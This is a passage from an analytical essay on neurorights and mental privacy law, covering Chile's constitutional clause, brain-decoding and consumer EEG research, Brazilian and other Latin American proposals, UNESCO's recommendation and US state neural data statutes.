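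The AI bill had never become law, so it would be unfair to say the government dismantled a protection. A government that wins an election on a different programme can be expected to change bills it inherits. Kast is also not alone in favouring a lighter approach, since the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The episode does show how easy a protection is to change while it is still a bill, because the government only had to propose a different text and didn't need a majority for repeal.

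In July 2026 the Chamber approved another AI bill in general, accepting its main idea before settling the details. The bill deals with deepfakes, AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice. Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026) reports that 128 deputies voted in favour and that the bill recognizes a "right to digital integrity" and sets requirements for platforms and people who create content.

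Digital integrity is a new named right, much like the neurorights, but deputies are creating it by ordinary statute, even though their 128 votes were 39 more than the Chamber would have needed to put it in the constitution. Article 20 does not list digital integrity, so a woman who finds a fake video of herself online could not bring a protection action based on the new right alone. She would have to show that the video also violated a listed right, such as her privacy, honour or psychological integrity, which would usually not be difficult. But a statute lets Congress attach duties for platforms to the right from the start and rewrite them when the technology changes. For a technology as new as deepfakes, a statute seems the better choice, provided that the bill passes with those duties intact.

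### Why the clause was easier to keep

The clause's survival is weak evidence that constitutional protections last, because hardly anyone had a reason to attack it. The clause costs companies little, since its instruction about the brain applies to lawmakers, who have left the neurorights bill stalled. The data law would cost companies a great deal, because it requires them to document consent, answer requests and report security breaches, and exposes them to fines. Companies and ministries push back against such rules, and pressure to delay one is partly a sign that it would have an effect.

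A fair comparison of the two would need an entrenched rule as demanding as the data law. Suppose Congress had kept the senators' original ban on technological interference without consent. Headset makers, hospitals and researchers would all have wanted exceptions, and Congress might well have amended the ban within a few years. Entrenchment would have made amendment harder, but perhaps not by much, given that 33 senators agreed to postpone the data law. That number is only a rough guide, because senators may be more reluctant to vote against a constitutional right than to change a date.

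The constitution did not protect the data law from delay either. Article 19, number 4, has left the details of personal data protection to statute since 2018, but Congress took more than six years to pass the modern law. If the new start date holds, people will have waited over nine years for it to take effect. Still, the constitutional mandate made the subject hard for Congress to drop.

The data law also held up better than its postponement suggests. A centre-left president proposed it, work continued under a conservative one, a left-wing one signed it, and another conservative asked for more time without weakening its duties. Kast's bill even gave the agency a larger board. Broad agreement among the parties protected the law through these changes of government more than any special majority did. Its weak point was administrative, because nobody had set up the agency, and a two-thirds rule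 would not have solved that.

Statutes are still easier to reverse if that agreement breaks down. The Constitutional Court classified the provision creating the agency as organic law, which requires a majority of all sitting members to change, so 78 deputies and 26 senators could abolish the agency. Congress can change most of the companies' duties with a majority of those present. A government hostile to data protection could remove the law's main protections in one session. Claimants could still go to court under the 2021 clause and the older guarantees in article 19, but the agency, its inspectors and the fines would be gone.

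Until October 2027, a Chilean who buys a headset can rely on the same tools Girardi had in 2022: the clause, the protection action and the 1999 data law.

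## What "brain activity" covers and what AI can infer without it

The 2021 clause singles out "brain activity", on the assumption that threats to the mind will come through signals from the brain. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 only partly supports that assumption. Researchers can turn brain signals into sentences, but they need surgical implants or a room-sized scanner to do it well. Headsets like Girardi's produce rough scores that few outsiders have checked. Meanwhile, software can estimate a person's mood, health or intentions from heartbeats, muscle activity and messages, none of which the clause mentions.

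### From brain signals to sentences

Implants give the best results. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review of implanted devices, describes a person with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, whose implant turned attempted speech into text with 97.5% word accuracy over more than eight months. That person wanted the device to pick up the words, but mental privacy is more at risk if an implant can also pick up words that someone only thinks.

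Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, with four people whom ALS or a stroke had left unable to speak intelligibly. All four had electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Three of them imagined saying sentences, which software decoded in real time. The researchers also looked for inner speech they had not asked for. When one participant had to remember a sequence of three arrows, software could tell the arrows apart, apparently because the participant was silently repeating the directions. When two participants counted coloured shapes, the decoded numbers rose as they counted. But when people were asked to think freely, for example about a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish. The team also trained a decoder to ignore inner speech, and built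 a lock that keeps decoding off until the user thinks of a keyword.

Without surgery, the choice of scanner matters a lot. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 35 volunteers typing short Spanish sentences from memory. Some sessions used EEG and others magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The EEG system had 61 channels, according to *From Thought to Action* (2025), a companion paper, but its output rarely made sense. One of the best EEG results turned "la presencia de los tipos impone los retos" (the presence of the types imposes the challenges) into "la declarada de los celos eran a los actos", which is meaningless. In the MEG data, the software tended to confuse letters that are close together on the keyboard, so it was mainly decoding the brain's commands to the fingers.

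*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, June 2026) reported a second version, which used only MEG and far more data per person. The table gives error rates, which count wrong, missing and added words or characters. Word and character error rates are not directly comparable, because one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong.

| Study | Signal and task | People | Training data per person | Error rate |
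|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunz and colleagues | Implant, imagined speech, 50-word vocabulary | 3 | Up to 1 hour, plus earlier recordings of attempted speech | 14–33% of words |
| Kunz and colleagues | Implant, imagined speech, 125,000-word vocabulary | 2 | As above | 26–54% of words |
| Lévy and colleagues | EEG, typing | 20 | About 200 sentences | 67% of characters |
| Lévy and colleagues | MEG, typing | 20 | About 250 sentences | 32% of characters |
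| Zhang and colleagues | MEG, typing | 9 | 10 hours | 39% of words |

In the newest study, the system's error rate was 22% for the best participant, and about half the sentences had at most one wrong word. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) describes the system as capable of real-time decoding, but The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) reports that it cannot work in real time. The Next Web also notes that the system learns from typing, which the paralysed people it is meant for cannot do.

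Decoding speech that people merely hear is much harder. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) puts the best word error rate for full sentences, without implants, at 88%. Some published results are also inflated because researchers tell the software when each word starts and ends, which reveals the word's length and so helps identify it. In practice the software would have to find those times itself. In *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (2026), detectors caught only 61% of word beginnings and wrongly reported many others. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) describes results for inner speech as markedly worse than for heard or spoken language. One unusually large inner-speech experiment used a vocabulary of only five words.

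These limits may not last, because accuracy keeps improving as researchers collect more data. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* describes an experiment in which one person read aloud for 175 hours while wearing EEG electrodes. The software picked the right segment of speech out of 512 candidates 48.5% of the time, and its accuracy was still rising with more data. Recordings from other people also help. According to *Text Without Typing*, an article on Meta's second version, the median participant's word error rate fell from 66.5% to 47.8% when the software learned from everyone's data instead of only that person's. A company that stores recordings from thousands of customers could therefore become better at decoding each of them. That gives Congress a reason to protect recordings that reveal little today, as the clause instructs.

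### What a headset can score

The Insight has five electrodes, and headbands usually record only one to four channels, according to *Smart Wearable EEG Devices*. Consumer equipment does pick up brain signals. *Evaluating portable EEG* compared a 32-electrode consumer-grade system with two research systems. All three detected the alpha rhythm, a slow wave that strengthens when people close their eyes, though the effect was smaller on the consumer system. Detecting this rhythm is still far from measuring stress.

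Companies bridge that distance with software. Emotiv built its scores from in-house experiments meant to put people into a particular state, such as attention. Where possible, its researchers checked that state through observation, biometric readings and surveys. Emotiv's *Performance metrics* defines stress as how comfortable a person is with the current challenge, and a high score can mean that they feel overwhelmed. Another page with the same title defines stress as emotional tension during a task and describes Emotiv's metrics as scientifically validated. The two ideas are related, but a person can be tense without feeling overwhelmed, so it isn't obvious what a validation study should compare the score with.

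*Improving career guidance accuracy through EEG-based vocational interest assessment* found that Emotiv's "Interest" score correlated with what people said about their own interests, but acknowledged that the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect the calculation. The wider research on stress is also weak. Vos, Ebrahimpour and colleagues, in *Stress monitoring using low-cost electroencephalogram devices*, reviewed 69 papers and classed 58% of the studies as low-powered, meaning they had too few participants to give reliable results. Few studies tested their software on independent data or compared its results with levels of cortisol, the hormone that researchers treat as the standard measure of stress. Maimon, Baruchin and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Detection of Stress via hdrEEG*, did compare EEG markers with cortisol, heart data and people's own reports, but several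 of them work at Neurosteer, a neurotechnology company.

*Traditional Machine Learning Outperforms EEGNet for Consumer-Grade EEG Emotion Recognition* (Paredes Ocaranza, Yun and Paredes Ocaranza, 2025) shows why emotion-recognition software needs to be tested on independent data. The study used recordings from 23 people wearing a 14-channel Emotiv headset. The best software reached an F1 score of 0.945, where 1 means that it found every case and raised no false alarms. On a second set of recordings, made with different equipment, its score fell to 0.619 even after the researchers had adapted it. Conditions in a buyer's home probably resemble the second test more than the first.

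Evidence on meditation headsets is also disappointing, although it concerns whether they help people, not whether their scores are accurate. *Consumer-Grade Neurofeedback With Mindfulness Meditation* (Treves, Bajwa and colleagues, 2025) combined 21 randomized studies and found no evidence that users learned to change the brain signals the devices were training. Still, Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* reports that EEG can reveal broad states such as alertness and tiredness. That could be enough for an employer to tell which driver is falling asleep.

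An inaccurate score can still do harm. Emotiv adjusts each score to the user's own normal range, so a 70 means different things for different workers. A manager who used these scores to rank workers by stress would be making a mistake that could hurt the workers. A law that covered only accurate readings of the mind would not help them.

### Mental states from other signals

Software learns to recognize stress from EEG by finding patterns in the recordings of people whom researchers believe to be stressed. The same method works on any signal that changes with the mental state being detected. Pupils widen with mental effort, for instance, and some people speak more slowly when they are depressed. Phones, watches and virtual reality headsets already collect many such signals.

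*Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) cites research that has predicted sexual orientation, personality traits, drug use and mental health conditions from EEG, eye tracking or heart data. Eye tracking is especially useful in a virtual reality headset because the company also knows what was on the screen and can work out what caught the wearer's attention. Magee, Ienca and Farahany also read the privacy policies of 17 makers of brain-computer interfaces, virtual or augmented reality headsets and fitness trackers. Only Magic Leap explicitly guaranteed that it never collects biometric information from its headset. Samsung and the fitness company WHOOP indicated that they might use biometric data for marketing.

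Muscle activity can reveal what a person means to do without any measurement of the brain. In July 2025 researchers at Meta's Reality Labs reported in *Nature* that a wristband reading the electrical activity of muscles let people write at about 21 words a minute by moving their fingers as if holding a pen. The wristband picks up commands that the brain has sent through the spinal cord to the hand. Its software was trained on data from thousands of other people and worked for new users without individual training. The wristband is far more practical than a brain scanner, and Meta began selling a similar one with its smart glasses that September.

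Watches are much less impressive at detecting stress. In a 2025 study by psychologists at Leiden University and their colleagues, about 800 students wore Garmin watches for three months and reported their feelings several times a day. The watches' stress scores had almost no relationship with the stress the students reported. One likely reason is that the heart also speeds up with excitement or exercise. Inferences made without brain data therefore have as serious a validity problem as those made from headsets.

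Written text contains information that neither device has, such as what the person chose to talk about. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz reported in 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could estimate personality from Facebook posts without special training. The models' estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own questionnaire answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is too weak to judge an individual reliably, but a company targeting advertisements at millions of people needs only a small advantage. The inference is much easier when someone writes to a chatbot about losing sleep over a divorce.

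### The cognitive biometrics proposal

Magee and colleagues want the law to protect "cognitive biometric data", meaning neural data and other biometric or biosensor data that could be processed to infer mental states. The term also appears in the first draft of UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology, which Ienca and Farahany helped to write. Magee and colleagues read Chile's law as mainly covering direct data on brain activity, so it is less likely to protect data on heart rate and eye movements. In their view, lawmakers have borrowed the scientific category of neural data, which does not match the interest they want to protect.

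The proposal would add cognitive biometrics to the sensitive data that existing privacy statutes cover. Companies would need a person's explicit agreement, could collect only what a stated purpose requires, and would have to keep the data secure and let people see and delete it. The proposal also calls for devices to process raw signals themselves by default, or encrypt them, so that companies would not receive a readable recording.

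In *Beyond neural data*, a World Economic Forum article with the same main title, Pintarelli and Oxley (2025) also argue for protecting people from inferences about them, whatever technology is used. Oxley heads Synchron, which makes brain implants and has an interest in rules that do not single them out. The argument doesn't depend on his motives, however, and Ienca and Farahany, who don't sell implants, share the concern.

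The main objection is that almost any personal data can reveal something about the mind. A photograph can show a smile, and a step counter can show that someone has stopped leaving the house. Magee and colleagues limit their definition to data from the body and from biosensors. But because the definition depends on what somebody *could* infer, it would probably still cover much of what phones and cameras record, especially as software improves. If every app had to ask for consent to process such data, people would probably click "agree" as they do now.

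Magee and colleagues reply that laws on biometric identification face similar ambiguities, and that regulators can issue guidelines on unclear cases. This is a reasonable answer for a statute that a regulator enforces, but it works less well for a constitutional clause, because nobody issues guidelines on a constitution and people would have to wait for courts to rule.

The limit to biosensors also leaves out chat messages and browsing, which can reveal more than a pulse. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines emotion recognition systems as working from biometric data, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude software that detects emotions in written text from the Act's workplace ban on emotion recognition. A company barred from analysing its employees' faces for emotions could therefore analyse their emails instead.

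Some scholars think the brain deserves rules of its own. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste argue that mental privacy raises problems beyond those of traditional data protection, and they expect consumer devices to reach workplaces and possibly courtrooms. Ienca and Andorno argued in 2017 that nobody can filter their own brain signals, which supports this position. But few people can control their pupils or heartbeat either, so the argument justifies protecting involuntary signals in general and gives no reason to limit a law to brain signals.

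### One stress score, three sources

Suppose a call centre in Santiago gives its managers a stress score for each employee. Ana wears an EEG headset, Bruno wears a watch that measures his heartbeat, and Carla wears no device, but software analyses her chat messages with customers. All three score 80, and the manager moves them to worse-paid shifts. The legal question is which of these scores count as information from brain activity under Chile's clause.

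Ana's case is the easiest. The software calculated her score from a recording of her brain, and protecting only the recording would let the employer delete it and keep the score. But some of the information a headset produces doesn't come from the brain. Stanford Law School notes that Emotiv's Insight also detects facial expressions, which involve the muscles of the face. The Supreme Court did not have to separate the two kinds of information in Girardi's case, because it ordered Emotiv to delete everything connected with his use of the device.

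A wide reading would also include Bruno and Carla. The clause's Spanish word, *proveniente*, means "coming from", and the text does not require anyone to record the brain. The brain starts the stress response that speeds up Bruno's heart, as Vos and colleagues explain, and Carla could not write a message without brain activity. The senators behind the motion said they understood the brain to include its mental dimension, and Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues report that several scholars favour a broad interpretation for similar reasons. The clause's purpose also supports this reading, since the manager did the same thing to all three employees.

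But every sentence a person writes and every purchase they make also comes from brain activity in this sense. If Carla's messages count, so does nearly everything anyone does, and the instruction to protect brain activity "especially" no longer gives it any priority. A company could not know in advance which data fell under the stricter rules.

On a narrow reading, information comes from brain activity only if someone measured that activity, by any method. This includes Ana's recording and score but not Bruno's or Carla's. The narrow reading fits the drafting history better, because Pedro Maldonado's warning about devices that track blood flow was about how to measure the brain, and the committee chose wording that covers those devices. The text does not distinguish involuntary signals, such as Bruno's heartbeat, from voluntary ones, so it gives no basis for including Bruno and leaving out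 Carla.

The narrow reading is better. It gives judges a test they can apply, and it leaves Congress free to protect Bruno and Carla too, because the clause sets a minimum for what lawmakers must protect. The wide reading is most attractive when Congress has passed no law and a judge has only the constitution to rely on. Even then, Bruno and Carla could invoke the older guarantees of psychological integrity, private life and personal data, which apply wherever a score came from.

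But if Congress wrote strict rules only for brain data, the employer could replace Ana's headset with a cheaper watch like Bruno's, which would still give the manager a score to act on.

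## Constitutional proposals in Brazil and other countries

In June 2023, 27 Brazilian senators followed Chile's approach by proposing a new fundamental right, but the Senate has done almost nothing with the proposal since. That December, the state of Rio Grande do Sul added a phrase about mental integrity to its constitution. Politicians in Mexico and Uruguay have also suggested following Chile. None of these efforts has yet produced a rule that headset makers must obey.

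### Rio Grande do Sul

Article 235 of the constitution of Rio Grande do Sul, a Brazilian state, lists what the state's science and technology policy and research must respect. Amendment 85, of 20 December 2023, added "the mental integrity of the human being" to the list, which already included life, health, human dignity and the people's cultural values. The amendment did not mention the brain, neural data or consent.

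According to the Neurorights Foundation's *Neurorights in Brazil*, its representatives worked on the subject in July 2023 with Gabriel Souza, the vice-governor of Rio Grande do Sul, and Camila Pintarelli, a lawyer for the state of São Paulo. It reports that the amendment had unanimous support by October. The Foundation also writes that Rio Grande do Sul "officially incorporates neurorights into its constitution", which somewhat overstates the change, since the new phrase does not exactly match any of the five neurorights.

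The two-word phrase in article 235 is probably not very secure either, though a later majority would have little apparent reason to remove it. Three fifths of the state's deputies can amend the constitution in two rounds of voting, and they did so 85 times between 1991 and 2023.

### What a state clause can do

The federal constitution reserves civil, commercial, criminal and labour law to the national Congress and, since 2022, personal data protection as well. If a headset manufacturer sold the recordings of a woman in Porto Alegre, the state capital, federal law would govern her contract, her claim for damages and her data rights. Article 235 would give her almost nothing to use against the company.

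The amendment could matter more when the state is involved. Article 236 gives the state's research foundation at least 1.5% of net tax revenue, and the foundation could refuse to fund brain studies that lack proper consent. The state could also set conditions for research in its hospitals or for a trial of attention-scoring headbands in its schools. These rules would be useful, but the government could have adopted them without the amendment.

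The phrase also gives judges a standard for reviewing state and municipal laws, because the state's high court can strike down those that conflict with the state constitution. A town that ordered its drivers to wear EEG headsets might lose on that ground, but it would probably lose anyway because the order would also interfere with federal labour law and the drivers' privacy.

The constitution of Rio Grande do Sul went further with nuclear technology, setting specific rules. Article 256 required a popular vote before anyone built a nuclear power plant in the state, and article 257 restricted the transport and storage of nuclear waste. In 2020 the Supreme Federal Court struck down both because only the national Congress may legislate on nuclear activities. A state ban on selling neural data would probably fail for the same reason, and the 2023 phrase is safe partly because it requires so little.

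The deputies had a stronger model in their own constitution. Article 251 requires a public environmental impact study for projects that could significantly damage the environment. They could have required a similar study before a state body used neurotechnology on patients, pupils or employees. That requirement would have stayed closer to the state's own powers, and officials would have known when it applied.

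### The federal proposal, PEC 29/2023

PEC 29/2023 is a proposed amendment to Brazil's federal constitution (*proposta de emenda à constituição*). It would add an item to article 5, the main list of fundamental rights, requiring scientific and technological development to ensure mental integrity and algorithmic transparency, as provided by law. The journalist Rodrigues (2024), in *Bill outlines protection for mental privacy in the age of neurotech*, traces the amendment to a proposal from the Neurorights Foundation and to Chile's example. Pintarelli helped draft the amendment.

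| | Chile, 2021 clause | Rio Grande do Sul, Amendment 85 | Brazil, PEC 29/2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Right to life and integrity | Chapter on science and technology | List of fundamental rights |
| Interest added or named | Life, physical and psychological integrity, brain activity and its information | Mental integrity | Mental integrity and algorithmic transparency |
| Who must act | Anyone developing or using technology, and Congress | The state, in its policy and research | Not stated |
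| Later statute | Required, with special protection for brain activity | Not required | Expected, with no guidance on content |
| Status | In force | In force | No committee rapporteur by August 2026 |

Brazil's proposed federal amendment shares a weakness with the opening of Chile's clause, because it assigns a duty to "development", which nobody can sue. It also gives Congress less direction. Chile's Congress must at least protect brain activity, while Brazil's could satisfy the amendment with almost any law on the subject.

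On the other hand, the Brazilian wording does not require a threat to the mind to come through a brain recording. In the call centre example, the stress scores from Bruno's watch and Carla's messages could raise a question of mental integrity just as Ana's headset does. Algorithmic transparency could help all three find out how the software scored them. Context's *Hands off my brainwaves*, a Thomson Reuters Foundation report from 2023, describes the proposal as guaranteeing transparency for algorithms that process brain data, but the proposed item is not limited to brain data.

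"Mental integrity" may still be the wrong term for what the drafters feared most. In Ienca and Andorno's scheme, a company that secretly recorded someone's brain activity and sold the recording would violate a separate right, mental privacy. Rodrigues says the proposal also protects the privacy of mental data, so its supporters evidently read "mental integrity" more broadly. A judge might agree, but the drafters could have removed the doubt by adding "privacy".

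Brazil's 2018 data protection law already provides some of these protections. People can request a review of decisions that a computer makes alone and clear information about the criteria used. The law lists health, genetic and biometric data as sensitive, but not neural data. A bill introduced in the Chamber of Deputies in 2022, PL 522/2022, would add a definition of neural data to the law, which would settle more practical questions than the proposed addition to article 5 of the constitution.

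### Why the Senate did not take it up

Senado Federal's *Proposta de Emenda à Constituição n° 29, de 2023* (2023), the official record, lists the 27 senators who signed the proposal, which was filed on 13 June 2023. (The Foundation's timeline dates it a year too early.) A proposed amendment needs signatures from a third of the Senate, which is exactly 27 senators. The proposal had influential supporters. The signatories ranged from members of the governing Workers' Party to Hamilton Mourão, who had been vice-president under Jair Bolsonaro, and the first signatory, Randolfe Rodrigues, was then the government's leader in Congress.

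On 26 June the Senate's president sent the proposal to the constitution and justice committee, which had to choose a rapporteur, the senator who studies a proposal and recommends how to vote. The only later documents in the record are two letters from the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, a professional association, in October 2024. By August 2026 the committee had still not chosen a rapporteur. There has been no vote, and there is no sign of movement since August.

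The Senate moved much faster on AI. Its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced a general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in May 2023, and a temporary committee worked on it. The bill classifies AI systems by risk, based on their effects on people's lives and fundamental rights, as Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) explains. Senators proposed nearly 200 amendments before the full Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024. It went to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025, according to the Senado Federal record.

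The AI bill's two hundred amendments suggest that many people expected it to affect them. The proposed constitutional right drew no similar response, although it would be harder to change later. Passing it would take three fifths of each house in two rounds of voting, or 49 senators and 308 deputies, while the AI bill needed an ordinary majority. The committee never appointed a rapporteur for the proposed right. The threshold can't explain that, since an appointment takes no vote. More likely, senators who wanted to regulate algorithms had a more useful bill to work on.

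In Rede Onda Digital's *PEC quer garantir proteção da privacidade mental na era das neurotecnologias*, Pintarelli argues for acting early. She accepts that there are still few non-medical products, but says that neurotechnology patents doubled in five years and that lawmakers will miss their chance if they wait. This supports early legislation, but it is a weaker argument for starting with the constitution, since the proposed amendment went three years without a rapporteur.

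### Brazil's other route to a constitutional right

Brazilian scholars disagree about whether the country needs the amendment. López Valle (2026), in *Neurodireitos, agência humana e direito fundamental na Constituição brasileira*, argues that neurorights must be added to the constitution because existing rights to free thought, expression, conscience and privacy do not adequately protect people's cognitive activity. Resende, in *Neurorights as Fundamental Rights in the 1988 Federal Constitution*, thinks the constitution already implicitly contains neurorights. His list matches Ienca and Andorno's four rights rather than the Foundation's five.

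The text of article 5 supports Resende's position, because it says that its list does not exclude other rights that follow from the constitution's principles. Brazil's experience with data protection also supports it. Congress passed the data protection law in 2018. In 2020 the Supreme Federal Court suspended an order requiring telephone companies to give customer data to the national statistics institute, and treated data protection as a separate fundamental right, although the constitution did not yet mention it. Congress added the right to article 5 in February 2022.

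In that case lawmakers wrote the detailed rules first and added the principle to the constitution after a court had applied it. Chile did the reverse with neurorights, and PEC 29 would follow Chile's order. Brazil's earlier sequence seems safer to me for a new technology, because Congress knew what the right had to do when it amended the constitution. López Valle could reply that a court may decline to recognize an implicit right, leaving people without protection in the meantime. That is true, but people would also have to wait for a statute if PEC 29 passed.

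A neurorights amendment could be much harder to undo in Brazil than in Chile. Chile's Congress can remove its clause, but Brazil's constitution forbids even considering an amendment that would abolish individual rights and guarantees. Lawyers disagree about whether this rule protects rights that Congress adds later. If it does, Brazil could never repeal a neurorights clause, though Congress could still improve the wording if judges did not regard the change as weakening the right.

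Brazil would also have a better remedy than Chile if Congress never passed the statute that "as provided by law" calls for. A person who could not exercise the new right for that reason could use the *mandado de injunção*, as happened with public employees' right to strike. Much the same constitutional wording would also be close to permanent in Brazil but fairly easy to remove in Chile.

### Mexico, Uruguay, Argentina and Colombia

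A month after the Emotiv ruling, Context reported that lawmakers elsewhere in Latin America were weighing similar protections. Girardi's case gave them an example to cite. Emotiv told Context that it would promptly delete his account and data. It also said it had halted sales in Chile, which the court had not ordered.

Mexico's proposal reached the Chamber of Deputies in August 2023 and would have added a right to mental privacy, one of the five neurorights, to the constitution. Arturo Sánchez, an engineer who helped draft it, told Context that under the proposal nobody could violate people's privacy and integrity in their mental activity. If the text said this, it was closer to the Chilean senators' original ban than to the instruction Chile adopted, and a judge could have applied it without waiting for a statute.

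The legislature that received the proposal ended in August 2024 without adopting it, and the Mexican constitution still seems to contain no such right. The next Congress passed a sweeping constitutional reform of the courts within its first two weeks, and enough state legislatures ratified it almost immediately, so the difficulty of amending the constitution is a poor explanation. Mexico's governing coalition had the votes to add neurorights but had other priorities.

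In Uruguay the idea seems to have remained a suggestion. José Iglesias, an expert in neurorights and labour, told Context that countries in the region were looking to Chile's model. He worried that foreign companies collect data in Latin America and store it elsewhere, leaving consumers with little recourse. A constitutional right would not solve this without rules on foreign companies, such as the duty in Chile's new data law to keep a working contact address. Uruguay also requires a popular vote on every constitutional amendment, which is a lot to ask on a subject few voters have considered. Uruguay's constitution already protects unlisted rights inherent in human personality, so its courts could recognize mental privacy without an amendment.

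Argentina considered a narrower measure, a 2022 bill in the Chamber of Deputies (0339-D-2022) on neurotechnology in criminal proceedings. It would have required a judge's authorization and the accused person's consent before anyone used such techniques to infer mental activity. The bill did not copy the five neurorights or Chile's clause, but its rules covered a question about scanning suspects that Ienca and Andorno left open. Argentine bills lapse if neither chamber passes them within roughly two years, and this one did not become law. Amending the constitution would have been far harder, because Argentina has to elect a convention to do it and last held one in 1994.

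Colombia has not amended its constitution as Chile did, and probably has less need to. Its 2012 data protection law defines sensitive data as data that affect a person's privacy or could lead to discrimination if misused, and gives examples. A regulator could treat brain recordings as sensitive without a new law, which would be harder under Chile's 2024 statute. Colombians can also go to court quickly through the *tutela*, a constitutional action similar to Chile's protection action. A specific rule on neural data would still help companies know what to expect, but Congress could add it by statute.

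### Shared drafts and their promoters

Many of these proposals have the same promoters. Yuste and the Foundation worked with Girardi in Chile, inspired PEC 29 and took part in the talks in Rio Grande do Sul. In 2023 the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament (Parlatino) approved a model law on neurorights that broadly follows the Foundation's five rights. Parlatino brings together delegates from national congresses, but its model laws are not binding, so national legislators can introduce, change or ignore them.

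Shared drafts have advantages. Few state assemblies employ anyone who understands EEG, so a draft that neuroscientists have read can prevent basic mistakes. If several countries use the same definitions, a headset company can comply with all their rules more cheaply. A template doesn't have to stop debate, as the rewriting of the Chilean senators' text showed.

The Brazilian proposals received less scrutiny of this kind. Deputies in Rio Grande do Sul reportedly agreed unanimously, and the federal text never reached a rapporteur who might have asked what mental integrity covers. Nobody in the federal process had to explain why a clause that Chile can amend should join a list of rights that Brazil may be unable to shorten. A foundation in New York or a neuroscientist is unlikely to raise these questions of Brazilian constitutional law.

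Promoters also have a reason to count adoptions, because each new country or state makes the next one easier to persuade. In a list of adoptions, a two-word addition counts as much as a detailed statute. The Foundation's timeline presents Rio Grande do Sul as a success without mentioning that article 235 does not cover private companies. A legislator elsewhere relying on the timeline could easily conclude that the state had solved the problem.

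The drafts also assume that consent is adequate protection. Micaela Mantegna, an Argentine lawyer who works on the ethics of video games, told Context that there is a large commercial interest in asking people to tick some boxes and then using all their brain data. Neither Amendment 85 nor PEC 29 addresses this. Headset buyers most need to know what a company may not do with their data even with permission, and setting that out would take a longer text than any of these clauses.

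### The UNESCO recommendation

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in Samarkand in November 2025. It is the first global standard on the subject. It covers neural data and also addresses other data that companies use to infer mental states, so unlike Chile's clause, it does not depend on a brain recording.

The Recommendation calls for governments to require explicit consent and full transparency, and to discourage non-medical uses on children and young people, whose brains are still developing. It warns against using neurotechnology at work to monitor productivity or build profiles of employees, as the call centre did with Ana's headset. It also addresses products that could encourage addiction and marketing aimed at people while they sleep. Its call for governments to keep useful devices affordable resembles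 the Foundation's fourth right.

UNESCO mostly favours better use of existing rights. Its Recommendation refers to the inviolability of the human mind but builds on established rights such as privacy, freedom of thought and human dignity. It does not ask countries to amend their constitutions. Most of the measures it requests, such as workplace rules and limits on marketing, are ordinary legislation that a regulator would have to enforce. The Organization of American States took a similar approach in 2023, when its legal committee issued principles that treat neural data as sensitive personal data.

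Supporters of neurorights can still use the Recommendation, because a country may decide that its courts will apply an existing right to brain data only if the right has a new name. But a Brazilian senator who wanted to follow the Recommendation closely would do better to pursue the 2022 bill on neural data than PEC 29. UNESCO recommendations are not binding, and the organization's constitution requires member states only to submit them to the competent national authorities within a year of the conference. That period ended in November 2026. The United States, where Emotiv is based, is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December.

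## Neural data statutes in the United States

While the Latin American proposals waited in committee, six US states passed statutes that give companies explicit duties concerning neural data. Colorado acted first, in April 2024, followed by California that September, Montana and Connecticut in 2025, and Vermont and Delaware in 2026. None needed a new constitutional right. Most added a few lines to privacy laws that already had a regulator and fines.

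Colorado and Montana passed their neural data bills by margins almost as lopsided as Chile's. Colorado's bill passed the House by 59 to 3 and the Senate by 34 to 0, according to LegiScan's *Protect Privacy of Biological Data* (2024). Montana's bill, which had a Republican sponsor, passed by 49 to 1 in one chamber and 99 to 0 in the other, according to Privacy Daily's *Montana Could Soon Be 3rd State with Neural Data Privacy Law* (2025). Legislators in both states cited the existing privacy right in their state constitution as their starting point.

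### Four states, four definitions

All these definitions start from information that comes from measuring the nervous system, which extends well beyond the skull. The brain and spinal cord are the central nervous system. The peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body, including those that help control the heart, pupils and muscles. A law that covers both could, read literally, apply to a watch that measures heartbeats. The first four states each handled this problem differently.

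The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) covers data from both the central and peripheral nervous systems, provided that a device can process the information. But it makes neural data a type of "biological data", defined as data used or intended to be used for identification. If that condition applies to neural data, a company can turn a customer's brain recording into a stress score without triggering the law, as long as it isn't trying to identify anyone. The definition could also mean that all neural data count, because it ends with the words "includes neural data". The bill's opening declaration supports this second reading, since it lists neural data separately and includes a finding that they always contain information that may link them to a person. The definitions fit the first reading better. An earlier version, summarized by Colorado Capitol Watch, had no identification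 condition. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, reportedly pushed for the condition.

California's SB 1223 also covers both the central and peripheral nervous systems but excludes information "inferred from nonneural information". This leaves out a stress score based on heart rate, but one based on EEG should still count because the software infers it from neural information. The exclusion was in the bill by late June 2024, and Mahoney (2024) described it to the board of the state's privacy regulator in July in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*. The California Assembly's committee analysis lists the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another technology trade group as opponents. TechNet reportedly argued that mentioning the peripheral nervous system would bring in nearly any technology that records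 human behaviour, but legislators kept the reference.

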